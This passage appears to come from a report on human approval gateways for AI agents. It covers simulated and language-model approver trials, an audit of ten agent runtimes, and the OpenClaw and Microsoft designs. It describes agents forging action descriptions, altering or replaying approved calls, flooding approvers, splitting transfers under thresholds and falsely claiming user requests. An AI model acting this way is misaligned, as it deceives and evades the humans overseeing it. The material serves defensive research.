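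ASU's signature doesn't cover the words on the screen. IETF's *OASNT* (2026), an individual's draft rather than an adopted standard, proposes that the phone sign hashes of both the action and the displayed text, an approach it calls "What You See Is What You Sign". Another individual draft, IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), points out that existing standards can attest that a platform or workload is trustworthy, but not that a named person authorised an action.

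### Trials with simulated approvers

Kodathala and colleagues tested ASU with programs that imitate different kinds of approver, rather than with human subjects, and chose the programs' error rates themselves.

The 27,108 scripted trials covered 28 attack variants and nine approval designs, all built into the same gateway so that only the design differed. Four of the attacks, including changing the arguments and using an approval twice, took place after approval. All four succeeded every time when the approval was tied only to a run or session. None succeeded against ASU with a simulated approver that reads the main fields and misses some differences.

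The second set of tests used AgentDojo, the benchmark for hidden instructions. The researchers formed 609 pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's. In the tests with forged descriptions, the agent claimed to be taking the action the user wanted while its call carried out the attacker's. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| What the approver gets | Approver that compares what it sees with the task | Approver that believes any text from the agent |
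| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's description | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| A request for a one-time code | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| A card with only payee and amount | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| The full card, with the agent's explanation | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| The full card, without the explanation | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The drop from 0.54 to 0.03 is a best case, because the comparing approver checks the whole card against the one the user's task should produce, more reliably than any person could. The remaining 0.03 came entirely from actions the policy allowed without asking for approval, such as fetching a web page. For the believing approver, the full card made no difference until the researchers removed the explanation, so a designer who expects hurried operators has good reason to leave the explanation out.

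The result for attacks after approval depends less on the approver's behavior, because the gateway rejects any approval that has been changed or already used, no matter who gave it.

### Language models as approvers

Some products already send approval requests to a language model. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine vendors as approvers, giving them 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. Each model saw every request in three forms: the agent's description, a full card, and a card without the explanation.

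The models caught 30% of the attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the full card. Every model did better with the card, with rates ranging from 13% to 52% on the description and from 90% to 100% on the card. From the description, no model caught an extra recipient, a forged account of the action or hidden text. But the models caught 96% of the attacks that used a look-alike web address, because the description repeated the suspicious address.

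The card also made the models refuse 16 per cent of the harmless requests, whereas they had refused none when shown the description. Most of these refusals seem to come from the test materials. The researchers had replaced message bodies with placeholders, which only the card displayed, and the models gave the placeholder as the reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the rate would be about 2 per cent, assuming the models gave their real reasons. The catch rate for attacks would still be 0.92 if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder were counted as a miss.

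Removing the agent's explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. These models apparently used the trusted fields when they had them, unlike the simulated approver that believed the agent. The researchers wrote a small number of attacks by hand and didn't tune them against particular models, so the explanation could still mislead some models. The models also knew exactly what the user had asked for, and an approver without the original request would have had nothing to compare with the card.

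### Ten agent runtimes

Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes. They tested nine and read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. Some runtimes have two approval mechanisms and one has none, so the table lists counts of mechanisms, not runtimes.

| Property | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The approved action can't change before it runs | Of 8 mechanisms measured, 3 passed, 1 passed in part and 4 failed |
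| One approval runs the action only once | Of 7 measured, 2 passed; in 5, restoring saved state let the action run again |
| The number of pending approvals has a limit | None of the 7 measured had one |
| The runtime produces a safe display | Mostly left to the developer; only OpenClaw's card escapes invisible characters and limits length |

OpenAI's SDK passed the first test because it does not resume a run if the arguments differ from the approved ones. LangGraph and Agno failed because they execute whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes. Google's ADK partly passed because it rejects mismatched approvals but doesn't protect against someone who can edit its database.

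Published version ranges for this flaw may be unreliable, so an assessor should test the installed version. An earlier report listed Agno versions up to 3.0.9 as affected, but the researchers still found the flaw in 3.1.3, the latest release they tested.

These results apply to each runtime's approval step as supplied. A developer can close several of the gaps by storing the call and its nonce where the agent can't change them and letting only a trusted service resume the run.

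### OpenClaw and Microsoft

When a command for a connected device needs approval, OpenClaw stores a plan with the exact command, working directory, agent and session. After approval, it runs the stored plan, but refuses if the caller has changed any of these details.

A command's effect also depends on files. The command `python3 report.py` stays the same when someone rewrites `report.py`. OpenClaw therefore tries to identify the file that a script command will run and denies the run if that file changes after approval. If it can't identify exactly one such file, it doesn't offer an approval.

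The documentation calls this file check "intentionally best-effort". A script may load other files, and OpenClaw doesn't claim to track them all, so an agent that can edit one of those files might still change what an approved command does. Running the command from a read-only copy of the whole folder would close this gap, but would add the step of making the copy.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is for actions with named arguments, such as bank transfers. Its *Tutorial 38* shows how a developer can require approval for every transfer and send the requests to a chat service. One example transfers $5,000 to account ACC-789, but the sample chat message contains only the name of the rule, the word "transfer" and a few other details, without the amount or the account. An approver who saw only that message would not know which transfer they were approving. The setup does fail closed, refusing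 the transfer if there is a timeout, an error or no approval handler.

In June 2026 Microsoft accepted a stricter design, ADR 0030. According to Kodathala and colleagues, it hashes the whole action, accepts each approval only once and refuses an action that has changed. They consider it the strongest outside design they tested. Its canonical form has a small problem because it writes some decimal numbers in a Python-specific format. A program written in another language would compute a different hash for three of five sample numbers. It would then reject a valid approval, which is inconvenient but not dangerous.

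OpenClaw's binding thus has to track what a command uses in the file system and can miss something, while ADR 0030 can cover everything in a well-defined action. But ADR 0030 lets the developer decide how the action is displayed, while OpenClaw supplies a careful display. Neither has the operator's device sign the action.

A sound binding also has to apply on every route to approval. *ADR-132* (2026), a design record from a project for the web publishing system TYPO3, reports that one of the project's approval interfaces checked the hash of what the reviewer had seen, while another didn't return a hash. It also describes a fault where the program executed an approved action even if it had failed to record who approved it.

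### Flooding the approver

An agent that can't forge an approval can keep asking until it gets one. Attackers already do this with login prompts, sending them repeatedly until the user accepts one. In the trials by Kodathala and colleagues, flooding always succeeded against a simulated approver when the gateway set no limits. ASU's default limits allow one pending card per session and six calls a minute, and lock the agent out after three refusals. With limits on, flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower.

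Limiting how many times an agent can ask for approval doesn't make the approver less likely to make a mistake on each request. If an approver wrongly accepts one harmful request in five, an agent that makes three such requests gets at least one approved with probability 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49.

Fewer prompts may keep the operator more attentive, but every action the gateway no longer asks about goes through without the operator's review. The researchers simulated this trade-off for an approver that grows tired over ten tasks. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway asked about everything and in 62% when it asked about nothing. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of the policies depended on how quickly the approver was assumed to tire, so these figures don't identify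 a best policy.

AWS recommends basing the level of review on risk, with read-only operations running freely and financial transactions getting the strictest review. It recommends using fixed rules to set that level, because hostile text could lead a language model to classify a dangerous request as harmless.

### Actions the policy already allows

An approval requirement doesn't stop actions that fall below its threshold. In one of the scripted attacks, the agent split a $500 transfer into ten payments of $50, each too small to need approval. This always worked until the researchers limited the total. By default, ASU's gateway requires approval again after five actions or $200 within ten minutes, even if the operator has given a standing approval.

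In another attack, the agent wrote to its own memory and claimed that the user had requested it. The policy allowed such writes at a user's request, and the gateway had no evidence of who had made the request except the agent's claim. On port 7000, the deployment agent could similarly label an installation as a routine restart. The gateway should determine the type of action from the call itself, and require approval if it can't.
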